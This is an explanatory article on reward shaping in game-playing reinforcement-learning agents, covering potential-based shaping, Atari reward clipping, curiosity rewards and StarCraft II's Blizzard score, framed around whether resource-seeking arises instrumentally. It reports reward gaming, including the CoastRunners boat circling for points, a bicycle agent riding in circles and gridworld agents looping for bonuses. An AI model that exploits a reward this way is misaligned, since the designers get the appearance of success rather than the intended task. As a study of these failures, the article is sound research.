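# Rewards that pay game-playing AI agents for resources

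## How extra rewards work and what removing them can show

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, without telling it which actions are good. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, and at each step it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that behaviour which brings more reward becomes more likely.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In a strategy game, part of a policy might amount to "when a worker is idle, send it to the nearest mine". The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole game. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its original amount, and at γ = 1, delay makes no difference. The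 optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. Training is meant to bring the agent's policy close to it, and many training methods keep running estimates of value, the return the agent can expect from a given situation onwards.

In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does.

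### Why designers pay for more than winning

The obvious reward for a game is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this a win-only or sparse reward, and it matches what the designer wants. But a win in a strategy game can come after thousands of actions, and the reward doesn't show which of them mattered. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives this difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, as the reason for altering rewards. An untrained agent that acts more or less at random may also never win, so it would get the same reward in every game and have nothing to learn from.

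Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show that failure in a small experiment in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid where a line of lava with a single opening separated the start from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal died often at first. After about 100,000 steps they had learned not to die, and most of their failures were time-outs. In 88% of the late time-outs, the agent had never crossed the line of lava.

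Designers add rewards for events during the game, and the result is a shaped reward. OpenAI, for example, rewarded its Dota 2 agents for gaining gold and experience as well as for winning. These extra rewards are sometimes called pseudo-rewards, though Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the term's meaning varies between sources. Here it means any training reward that is not part of the game's own objective. One explanation for why such rewards help, which Bahrpeyma takes from Laud and DeJong (2003), is that they reduce the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward.

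Extra rewards can also teach an agent unintended behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress on the way. It learned to ride in circles and collect the progress rewards again and again.

An agent may hoard gold because its designers rewarded it for gold, because gold helps it win games, or because its training began with recordings of human play and it copied humans who gather gold. In the second case, gold has instrumental value, which means it is valuable because it helps the agent reach something else. These causes can mix, and the third partly reflects the second, since humans presumably gather gold because it helps them win. Because the behaviour looks the same in all three cases, it helps to have a neutral term, acquisitive behaviour, for gathering, keeping or controlling resources whatever the motive. How much of this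 behaviour the extra rewards explain matters for a dispute in AI safety over whether a drive for resources must be built in or arises because resources help with almost any goal.

### A game in which mining pays better than winning

In a toy game, the opponent's base is open on the first step, and an agent that attacks immediately wins and gets a reward of 1. If the agent does anything else, the base closes permanently. The agent can then mine one unit of gold per step for ten steps, and the game ends on the eleventh with no winner. Under a win-only reward, attacking returns 1 and mining returns 0.

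To teach the agent about the economy, the designer adds a reward of 0.2 for every unit of gold mined. Attacking still returns 1, but mining now returns 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the best policy under the new reward is to mine until time runs out. A stronger learning algorithm would make things worse, because it would find that policy sooner. Ordinary discounting doesn't fix the problem either, because at γ = 0.9 the ten mining rewards still add up to about 1.30, more than the 1 for attacking.

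If the reward for gold is 0.05 a unit, mining returns 0.5 and attacking is best again. Whether a reward for gold changes the best policy therefore depends on its size relative to the reward for winning and on how often the agent can collect it. A one-off bonus can also change the best policy, since a single reward of 1.5 for the first unit of gold would exceed the reward for winning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains in general terms that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which course of play is best. It adds that bonuses repeated at every step are a more direct problem, because they can favour longer games and delayed endings.

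Loosening the rules slightly, so that the base stays open all game, is enough to make the agent delay the ending. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of gold, it now does best by mining for ten steps and attacking on the eleventh, for a return of 3. It wins every game, as does an agent that attacks at once, but it finishes with ten units of unspent gold that it mined only for the extra reward.

### Payments that cancel

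Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy alone. The designer first gives a score, called the potential and written Φ (phi), to every state of the game, where a state is everything about the current situation that bears on what can happen next. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s', it receives the extra reward

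F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, each state has a score, and the agent's extra reward for a move is the score of the state it arrives in, discounted by one step, minus the score of the state it left. This extra reward is generally positive when the agent moves to a higher-scored state and negative when it moves back to a lower-scored one.

We can redo the mining game with Φ equal to 0.2 times the agent's stock of gold, γ = 1, and Φ = 0 once the game is over. Each unit mined raises Φ by 0.2, so each mining step earns 0.2, as before, and after ten steps the agent has collected 2. When time runs out, Φ falls from 2 to 0, so the last step gives a reward of 0 − 2 = −2 and the mining agent's total is 0. The agent that attacks at once never holds any gold, so it earns nothing from the shaping and 1 from the win, which makes attacking the best strategy again.

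| Plan (γ = 1) | Win-only reward | Plus 0.2 per unit mined | Plus potential-based payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mine for ten steps, then time out | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mine for ten steps, then attack (base stays open) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Without discounting, an early win and a late win are worth the same, and the cancelling payments keep them equal, as the last row shows. These payments remove a reason to hoard but don't add a reason not to. An agent that mines five units of gold collects 1 and gives it back when it spends the gold on soldiers, whereas under the plain payment for mining it keeps what it collected.

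None of this is special to the mining game. For a game of three steps at γ = 1 the extra rewards are (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂). Every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only Φ₃ − Φ₀ is left. With discounting, the extra rewards over a game of T steps add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the opening state and s_T the final one. If the final state scores zero, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), a number that the agent's choices cannot touch. Every policy's return from that opening state shifts by the same amount. It follows, as Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, that the whole ranking of policies survives, and not only the one at the top.

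In its basic form, the guarantee requires that Φ depend only on the state and that the formula use the same γ the agent trains with. If the agent discounts and the designer adds the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), the guarantee no longer holds. In games, the easiest condition to break is that Φ must be zero at the end. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. If the worthless ending has a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the shaped agent does better at the worthless ending for any γ above 10/99. In the mining game, leaving Φ at 2 when time runs out has the same effect. The bonus for mining is never taken back, so mining has a return of 2 and the agent goes back to mining. Grześ's analysis covers time-outs as well as proper endings, because any state where a game stops counts as its last. In long games with discounting,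 the error can be small. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left Φ at its usual value at their time limit of 324 steps, where γ = 0.99 shrinks the leftover to about 4% of Φ.

If the potential is set to zero at the end of every game and the task rewards only reaching the goal, all games that miss the goal have the same return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) treats this as a drawback and deliberately drops the zero to speed up learning more, which gives up the guarantee that the extra reward won't change which strategy is best. An extra reward that follows the potential-based formula may therefore still not cancel out, so it is worth checking what happens on the last step.

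*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the ranking of policies stays the same however wrong Φ's scores are, and even if they change during training, a result that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. Bahrpeyma adds that if the scores change, each step must score the state the agent left using the version of Φ in force when it left, and the next state using the version in force when it arrived.

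Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the game, any change to the rewards that lacks the potential-based form may produce a worse policy, except multiplying them all by a positive constant. As Bahrpeyma explains, this means that no other form is safe in *every* game. A flat reward for gold can still be harmless in a particular game, as the reward of 0.05 was. Finding such a reward in an agent's training recipe therefore shows that it could have distorted the agent's play, but not that it did.

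In self-play, the best policy depends on what the opponent does, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Grześ reports two independent proofs that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but shows that a non-zero potential Φ at the end of the game can create a new one. In a small coordination game, giving a large enough Φ to an outcome with a reward of −10 makes both agents going there an equilibrium. Even when shaping preserves the set, these results don't establish which equilibrium self-play will reach.

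### What cancelling payments still do to a learner

All of this concerns optimal policies, which agents still in training don't have. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) describes the theorem as being about the end point of learning rather than its speed. A bad Φ can slow learning without limit or steer exploration away from the useful parts of a game.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that an agent that receives potential-based extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with Φ as its initial estimate of how good each state is. Rewarding gold in this way is like starting the agent with the estimate that rich positions are good, then letting wins and losses correct it. A half-trained agent may therefore mine because of Φ, even though the extra rewards cancel exactly.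 Wiewiora's result is for tables of values, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the exact equivalence holds for neural networks, but the intuition probably carries over.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how far results in practice can depart from the guarantee. Across 160 runs on two grid tasks, one with lava and one with an ordinary wall, they kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the reward or the width of the agent's view. One version rewarded the agent for every move that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, without penalizing moves away. They calculated that an agent could earn a discounted return of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, roughly what reaching the goal was worth. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every game, much as the bicycle had circled. When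 the same distance signal was given in potential-based form, so that the rewards for moving closer and away cancelled, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

The cancelling rewards also had side effects. With the straight-line potential, 53% of early training games on the lava task ended in the lava, against 23% with no shaping. The potential, Φ, was a negative number that rose towards zero as the agent neared the goal, but it was also set to zero whenever the game ended, so stepping into lava raised it straight to zero. Halfway along the route, that step earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The difference cancels over a whole game, and dying is never the best policy. But the algorithm learns from the reward at each step, so early in training the larger reward led the agent into the lava more often.

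On the wall task, when the agents had a narrower view, three of ten runs with a potential based on the true shortest path fell into loops and never learned, while all ten unshaped runs learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small reward that agents received for standing still, but two of ten runs still failed after they reversed it. The cause is unknown. These experiments used tiny grids and agents without memory, so their failure rates are a poor guide to StarCraft or Dota. They do show that a reward that cancels out in theory can have a lasting effect on behaviour.

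### Three ways to test a payment

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The two natural ablations of a reward for resources are never giving it and withdrawing it partway through training. A different kind of test keeps the reward but makes the resource useless.

An agent can be trained from scratch without the extra reward, so that it is rewarded only for winning. If it gathers gold anyway, the extra reward was not necessary for gathering. If it also never saw human games, this is the cleanest evidence that gold's usefulness for winning is enough to make an agent gather it. The extra reward may still lead agents that receive it to gather more gold than they otherwise would, which can only be tested by comparing the amounts gathered with and without it. A result where the agent gathers nothing is harder to interpret, because the agent may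 have had no reason to gather or may never have learned to play, like the lava agents that never found the opening. Figures on gathering are therefore of little use without figures on how well the agent plays.

Removing the extra reward during training avoids that problem. The designer rewards the agent for collecting gold early on, when it needs guidance, then reduces that reward to zero and continues training on wins alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes et al., 2025) describes a formal version, published by Behboudian and colleagues in 2022, in which the extra rewards fade so that the original task alone determines the best policy by the end of training. If the agent gathers less gold once the extra reward is gone, the drop shows how much of the gathering depended on it.

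If the agent keeps gathering after the extra reward is removed, gold may help it win, or gathering may be a leftover habit that nothing has corrected. Suppose that, in the version of the toy game where the base closes after the first step, an agent has learned to mine in every game. Without the extra reward, mining returns 0, but the agent will keep mining unless it happens to try the attack and gets a better return to learn from. More training and more forced exploration make this less likely but don't rule it out. Potential-based rewards raise a similar difficulty. They give a well-trained agent no net incentive to gather over a whole game, but Φ may still have determined which habits the agent formed during training.

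To test whether an agent gathers a resource only when it is useful, experimenters can train it in a game where gold buys the soldiers needed to win, freeze its policy, and then have it play a version where gold buys nothing. If the agent stops mining, its policy responds to gold's usefulness, whereas continued mining shows that it gathers gold even when this doesn't help it win. An agent may keep mining even if it was never rewarded for gathering, because if gold helped in every training game, nothing in training separated "collect gold" from "collect gold when it helps". Identifying the cause therefore also requires knowing what the designers rewarded and whether the agent learned from human play. If nothing on the screen indicates that gold has lost its use, continued mining may reflect missing information rather than attachment to gold.

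Training the agent further in the changed game can show whether gathering fades once it no longer helps the agent win. If gathering doesn't fade, and the agent still receives a fixed reward for every unit, that reward is the most likely cause.

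## Atari: agents paid in points, and agents paid nothing

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from 1977. Its games became a standard test for learning agents after *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play them. Agents trained on these games usually get points as their reward. Unlike gold in a strategy game, which pays for soldiers, these points are no use to the agent within the game, except that a high enough score sometimes brings an extra life. If an agent collects points anyway, the obvious explanation is the reward, and the obvious test is to train another agent without it.

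### How a score becomes a reward

The Arcade Learning Environment runs each original game in an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console. At every step, the agent receives the screen image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Code written for each game reads the score and checks whether the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in score since the previous frame, so an agent whose score goes from 120 to 130 gets a reward of 10.

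Most of these games have no win condition apart from the score, so points are the game's own objective rather than an extra reward. Games award points for very different things. Ms. Pac-Man gives them for eating pellets and ghosts, Breakout for knocking out bricks, and Montezuma's Revenge for picking up treasure and keys. Survival often earns no points directly, but it gives an agent more time to score.

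The points are useless, but the objects that earn them may be useful. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the agent has to pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before its air runs out. A key in Montezuma's Revenge earns points and also opens a door, so an agent trained on the score might learn to fetch it for the points, for what lies behind the door, or for both.

A score can also reward doing nothing. In learning experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, taking no action did best of the policies compared in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, because it avoided losing points. An agent in Tennis can make the game last forever by never serving, which is one reason the software offers a time limit.

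### Clipping: when a ghost counts the same as a pellet

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN. It learned from the screen and the score, with the same settings for seven games, and outscored a human expert in three of them. Sharing settings is hard because scores differ so widely between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate that works for one of these games is likely to fail for the other.

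During training, Mnih and colleagues set the reward to 1 for any gain in score, −1 for any loss, and 0 for no change. This is called clipping because, for whole-number scores, it is the same as limiting each reward to between −1 and 1. They still judged the trained agents by the real score. They acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one.

A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth as much as 1,600 points, far more than a pellet, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1. In effect, this trains the agent to score often, regardless of how many points it earns each time. If it has time either to eat ten pellets or to catch one 1,600-point ghost, it gets ten times as much reward for eating the pellets, even though catching the ghost would add more to its real score.

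Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, tested whether clipping rewards changes how agents play. They trained agents on 57 games with clipped rewards and again with the real ones, using Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets to keep large scores manageable. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards gave ghosts no priority over pellets, whereas the agent trained on real rewards learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on real rewards learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which brings many points and opens the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved.

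The two versions differed only in the rewards for ghosts and pellets and the rescaling needed to learn from them, so this is good evidence that the reward determines which objects a score-trained agent goes after. The more accurate, unclipped reward doesn't always lead to a higher score. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored more in the long run, and van Hasselt and colleagues suggest as one reason that both agents used γ = 0.99 and so planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games.

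Clipping is still in use. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, a 2026 paper on reward bonuses, clips rewards in training but reports raw scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) criticises clipping because the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when they come from very different situations. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) avoids clipping by compressing the agent's estimates of future score with a function close to √(z + 1) − 1 for positive z. This turns 1,600 into about 39 and 10 into about 2.3, so large rewards still count for more than small ones. An agent described as "trained on the score" may therefore have learned from the score itself or only from a count of scoring events.

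### A boat that circles for points

An agent can also score highly without doing what the experimenters wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing browser game, not an Atari game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

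The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race. Its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The points for a full circle therefore did not cancel out, which changed the best policy. However, OpenAI had used the score supplied by the game's makers, as Atari researchers routinely do, rather than designing the reward itself.

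Circling in the lagoon doesn't bring the boat any closer to finishing or winning the race, but the points it earns there can explain the behaviour. OpenAI did not report training a second boat with a reward only for finishing, but it's hard to see what besides the points would have kept the first one in the lagoon.

### Taking the score away

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the score from training altogether. They used 54 environments, of which 48 were Atari games, and recorded the score only to see how the agents were doing. In its place, the agents got a reward for reaching screens that they predicted badly:

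r = ‖f(x, a) − e(x')‖²

Here x is the current screen, a is the agent's action and x' is the screen that follows. The term e(x') is a short numerical description of the new screen, f(x, a) is the agent's prediction of that description, and the reward r is the squared distance between the two. The predictor trains alongside the agent, so the reward for a familiar event shrinks and the agent has to find something else. Researchers call this curiosity, and they call a reward the agent generates for itself an intrinsic reward.

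Burda and colleagues also hid the end of the game from the learning algorithm, because that signal can reveal part of what the score rewards. In Breakout, an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive would already score well. With the signal hidden, dying only returned the agent to the opening screen. The agents still learned to avoid dying, apparently because they had seen the opening many times and could predict it well.

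The score still rose in most games. Agents beat random play in 75% of the Atari games when their descriptions of the screen came from a network trained to work out which action had been taken, and in 70% when the descriptions came from a fixed random network. The paper also gives figures of about 71% and 67%, respectively, for most of training. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

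In Breakout, an agent can learn to score points without being rewarded for them. Each time the ball knocks out bricks, the remaining wall forms a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full, familiar wall. An agent that seeks new patterns therefore has to keep the ball in play and break bricks, which also raises the score.

In Pong, the curiosity-driven agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, which Burda and colleagues read as a sign that it was maximising bounces of the ball and not points. They also trained an agent to control both paddles in a two-player version. Its rallies eventually became so long that the emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. Unlike a reward for points, which favours winning rallies, the curiosity reward gave the agent no reason to end them.

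Burda and colleagues suggest that following curiosity often raises an agent's score because of how people design games. Designers encourage players to continue by showing them new things as they progress, and they tend to place points along the same path. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity-driven agents could do worse than random play.

The score display may also contribute. The agents learned from images of the screen, and digits that change when points arrive might be hard to predict. If so, some of the collecting depends more on the score than it appears to.

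### How many points the reward adds

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) trained agents with and without the score on the same games, for 100 million frames each. This gives a more useful comparison than random play, which is easy to beat. They tried two kinds of curiosity. ICM is the prediction-error method that Burda and colleagues built on, and RND rewards screens on which one network fails to match the output of a fixed random network. The table gives the average game reward per step over all of training.

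| Game | Random play | ICM only | RND only | Score only | Score and ICM | Score and RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 | 1.738 | 1.099 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.216 | 0.0003 | 1.062 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, the agents that weren't rewarded for points collected slightly more than the agent trained only on points. In Seaquest, they collected about as many as random play, while the agent trained only on points collected about five times as many. The reward therefore explains almost none of the point-collecting in Breakout and nearly all of it in Seaquest. Each result comes from a single training run, so small gaps mean little, but the difference between the two games is large.

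The exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must make a long sequence of correct moves before it scores any points. The agent rewarded only for score did no better than random play, much like the lava agents that never found the opening. The agent rewarded only by RND scored some points, and the one rewarded by both scored about 20 times as many, so rewarding points made a great difference once curiosity had led the agent to them.

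Matusch and colleagues also measured how strongly the score correlated with three statistical measures of exploration across their agents. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. This fits the idea that points and novelty coincide in some games but not in others, although seven agents per game are too few for statistical significance.

More recent curiosity methods collect more points, though rarely as many as people do. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025) trained agents on 18 Atari games without using the score. Their agent averaged 1,358 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 380 for their version of the older method. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reproduces the usual reference scores for Ms. Pac-Man, which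 are 307 for random play and 6,952 for a professional human tester. If random play is 0% and the human is 100%, the agent reached about 16%. It reached about 79% in James Bond but stayed below 1% in Seaquest, where it scored 402 points against the human's 42,055.

These results are a weaker test of removing the score than the 2018 study, because Santana and colleagues ended each training game when the agent died. Their curiosity reward is never negative, so an agent that lives longer generally collects more of it and has a reason to survive even when nothing new is happening. This may partly explain why their agent scored 47,540 in Atlantis, where random play scores about 10,000 and the earlier curiosity-driven agents had done badly.

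### Curiosity is a reward too

The 2018 agents got no reward for points, but researchers had built in a different reward, for curiosity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. By that definition, the curiosity reward and the score come from different sources, but training uses both in the same way.

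The choice of curiosity reward also matters. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards on visual tasks and found that rewarding novelty both within the current episode and over the agent's lifetime led to the best transfer to new tasks. A reward for surprise can lead an agent away from anything useful. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change its channel at random. Although the agent was also rewarded for reaching the goal, the television drastically slowed its learning because the unpredictable picture remained surprising.

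The removal test therefore supports only the claim that agents can learn to collect things they aren't rewarded for collecting, when doing so leads to something they are rewarded for. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks has instrumental value for an agent rewarded for novelty. This counts against the view that an agent must be rewarded directly for each thing it learns to acquire. It is weak evidence that most goals would produce the same habit, because curiosity is an unusually broad goal and the games were full of novelty designed for human players. The agents also couldn't spend points, so they had no reason to save them.

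Objects that are useful in the game are more relevant to the question. In Private Eye, a detective game, the player needs a gun to make progress on the case, and reaching it takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns a set of skills without using the score, and a separate network, trained on the score, decides when to use them. Each skill is rewarded for raising or lowering one slowly changing feature of the agent's surroundings, which often sends the agent to distant places. By 6% of the way through training, one skill had the agent reach the gun and pick it up.

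Nobody had rewarded that skill for picking up guns. But it may have been trained to reach a distant place where the gun happened to be, and it learned from experience gathered partly by the score-trained network. Its success shows that an agent can acquire a useful object without being rewarded for doing so, though it remains unclear whether the object's usefulness played any part.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather raw materials and make tools from them. They trained 13 agents on each of three rewards for a million steps. Two rewards were forms of curiosity, and the third was for achievements in the game. The agents trained on achievements did better on most measures of progress than those trained on curiosity alone.

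Lidayan and colleagues also let adults and children play for up to 20 minutes without showing them a score or telling them the aim. The adults did better than the curiosity-driven agents on every measure. But the adults already knew from experience what wood and tools are for, so their success is weak evidence of how much an agent without that experience would gather.

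## StarCraft II: agents paid for the size of their economy

Players of the strategy game StarCraft II must gather and spend resources to win, whereas Atari points can't be spent. In 2017, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released software that lets learning agents play StarCraft II. One of the available rewards was close to a running total of the agent's wealth, so the first experiments show what agents do when they are rewarded for the size of their economy.

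### How the game works

StarCraft II, released in 2010, is a real-time game, so players act continuously instead of taking turns. In the usual one-against-one match, each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. The players usually start at opposite ends of the map, each with one base and the same number of workers.

Workers collect minerals, which players need for all kinds of units and buildings, and vespene gas, which goes into upgrades and more advanced units. A worker travels to a cluster of minerals, gathers five, carries them back to base and repeats the trip without further orders. Players spend these resources on more workers, soldiers and the buildings that produce soldiers. Mineral fields run out, and adding workers stops helping once a cluster has about three, so in longer games players have to build new bases elsewhere.

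A player wins by destroying every enemy building, or if the opponent leaves the game. The game is a draw if about six minutes pass without either side collecting resources or building or destroying a structure (Opanowicz, 2021, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*). Players see only the areas near their own units, so they must scout to find out what the enemy is doing. A match can last from a few minutes to an hour, and early choices about what to build may not matter until the armies meet.

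Good play calls for a high income and small savings. In *Game Guide*, an article on Blizzard's website, Nebu advises players to produce workers constantly and always to spend, because spare production buildings are better than unused minerals. Deciding what to buy is harder. A Terran worker costs 50 minerals, according to the gaming site Altered Gamer, so it must make ten mining trips to earn that back. A player who buys too many workers may have too few soldiers when an attack comes.

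### The Blizzard score

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) offered researchers two rewards for the full game of StarCraft II. The first is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second is the change in the player's Blizzard score since the previous step. This score adds up the player's unspent resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Human players see it after a match, but the software gives it to agents throughout the game.

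A Roach, a Zerg soldier, costs 75 minerals and 25 gas (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *TSTARBOTS*).

| Event | Change in unspent resources | Change in value of own units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers bring in 75 minerals and 25 gas | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| The player orders a Roach | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| The Roach kills an enemy Roach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The enemy kills the player's Roach | 0 | −100 | −100 |

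Mining raises the score, losses lower it, and spending minerals on an army leaves it unchanged. Killing enemy units does not raise it, because the score covers only the player's own side, so an army is useful only for protecting what the agent already has. The code library *sc2 0.3.3*, which gives programs access to the game's data, lists the value of destroyed enemy units as a separate figure.

The reward has almost the same form as potential-based shaping, with the Blizzard score as the potential Φ. But the final score isn't subtracted from the agent's total reward when the game ends, and this reward replaced the one for winning instead of adding to it. As in the mining example, an agent that wins early gives up everything it could have mined in the remaining time.

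Vinyals and colleagues say that the score correlates with winning "to some extent". Networks they trained on 800,000 human games could only roughly predict the winner from what one player could see. Fifteen minutes into a game, the predictions were right 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The score does reward investment. It counts a new worker at its full price, so buying one doesn't lower the agent's reward, and everything the worker then brings back increases it. Discounting makes that gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. An agent that learned to maximise the Blizzard score against a weak opponent would therefore buy plenty of workers.

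### What the agents did in the full game

Vinyals and colleagues tested three network designs. One was adapted from earlier Atari agents, the second kept the spatial layout of the map throughout its processing, and the third added a memory to the second. They ran each design 100 times, each time with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate. Each run lasted 600 million steps, which is nearly seven years of play at the game's fast speed. The agents played Terran against the easiest built-in opponent, also Terran, and a match that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. This opponent avoids building large armies, and Opanowicz notes that people with little experience can beat it.

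None of the agents learned to win a single game, with either reward.

Most agents trained on the Blizzard score kept their starting workers mining and built nothing. They had to learn to do even that. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, describe an agent early in training that failed to keep its workers mining, a task people find trivial.

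The agents trained on the win-only reward found no workable strategy. The most successful one played as the Terrans, whose buildings can fly. It moved its buildings out of the enemy's reach, and the easy opponent then struggled to finish the game within 30 minutes. This was a sensible response, because the agent had never received the 1 for a win, so the only improvement available was from −1 for a loss to 0 for a tie.

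The agents rewarded only for winning never won, so they had no chance to learn that minerals help to win. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that agents gather resources only when they are rewarded for gathering them.

The behaviour of the score-trained agents is also hard to attribute to their reward alone. The reward explains why they protected their income, and it gave them no reason to attack, but it doesn't explain why they failed to add workers, which would have increased their reward. The difficulty of exploration is a likelier cause. An agent that picks almost at random from about 300 kinds of command will often interrupt its workers, and its reward drops as soon as it does. It can discover the benefit of leaving them alone much more easily than the benefit of adding a worker, which requires it to select its base, give the right order, wait, and get the worker to the minerals.

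Imitating human players worked better than training on either reward. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network only to predict human players' actions. When it played the game, it built army units, and it built more of them when it had learned from more recorded matches. Networks of this general kind could therefore represent a policy that spends resources, even though they hadn't found one by trial and error. DeepMind later used both human games and reinforcement learning to train AlphaStar, a much stronger agent.

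A single score can hide this mixture of success and failure. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing language models, separately measures resources collected per minute, the percentage spent, and the win rate. By those measures, most of the score-trained agents of 2017 would have collected resources steadily, spent hardly any of them and won no games.

### When income is the whole objective

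In the full game, an opponent can interfere with an agent's economy. Vinyals and colleagues also released seven mini-games for studying smaller parts of the game, each with its own reward. In CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent starts with a small base and is rewarded for the total minerals and gas it collects before time runs out. *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment* gives the time limit as 420 seconds. To do well, the agent needs to add workers and expand its base. In BuildMarines, the agent is rewarded for producing marines, a type of Terran soldier, but not for collecting the minerals it needs to produce them.

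A year later, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) tested two stronger agents on the same mini-games in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One agent had a module for working out relations between objects on the screen, and the other, included for comparison, did not. The table gives average scores from both studies.

| Player | CollectMineralsAndGas | BuildMarines |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | below 1 |
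| Best of many untrained networks | 2,318 | 8 |
| Atari design, 2017 | 3,356 | below 1 |
| Spatial design, 2017 | 3,978 | 3 |
| Spatial design with memory, 2017 | 3,351 | 6 |
| Relational agent, 2018 | 4,906 | 123 |
| Comparison agent, 2018 | 5,055 | 120 |
| Novice human tester | 6,880 | 138 |
| Human grandmaster | 7,566 | 133 |

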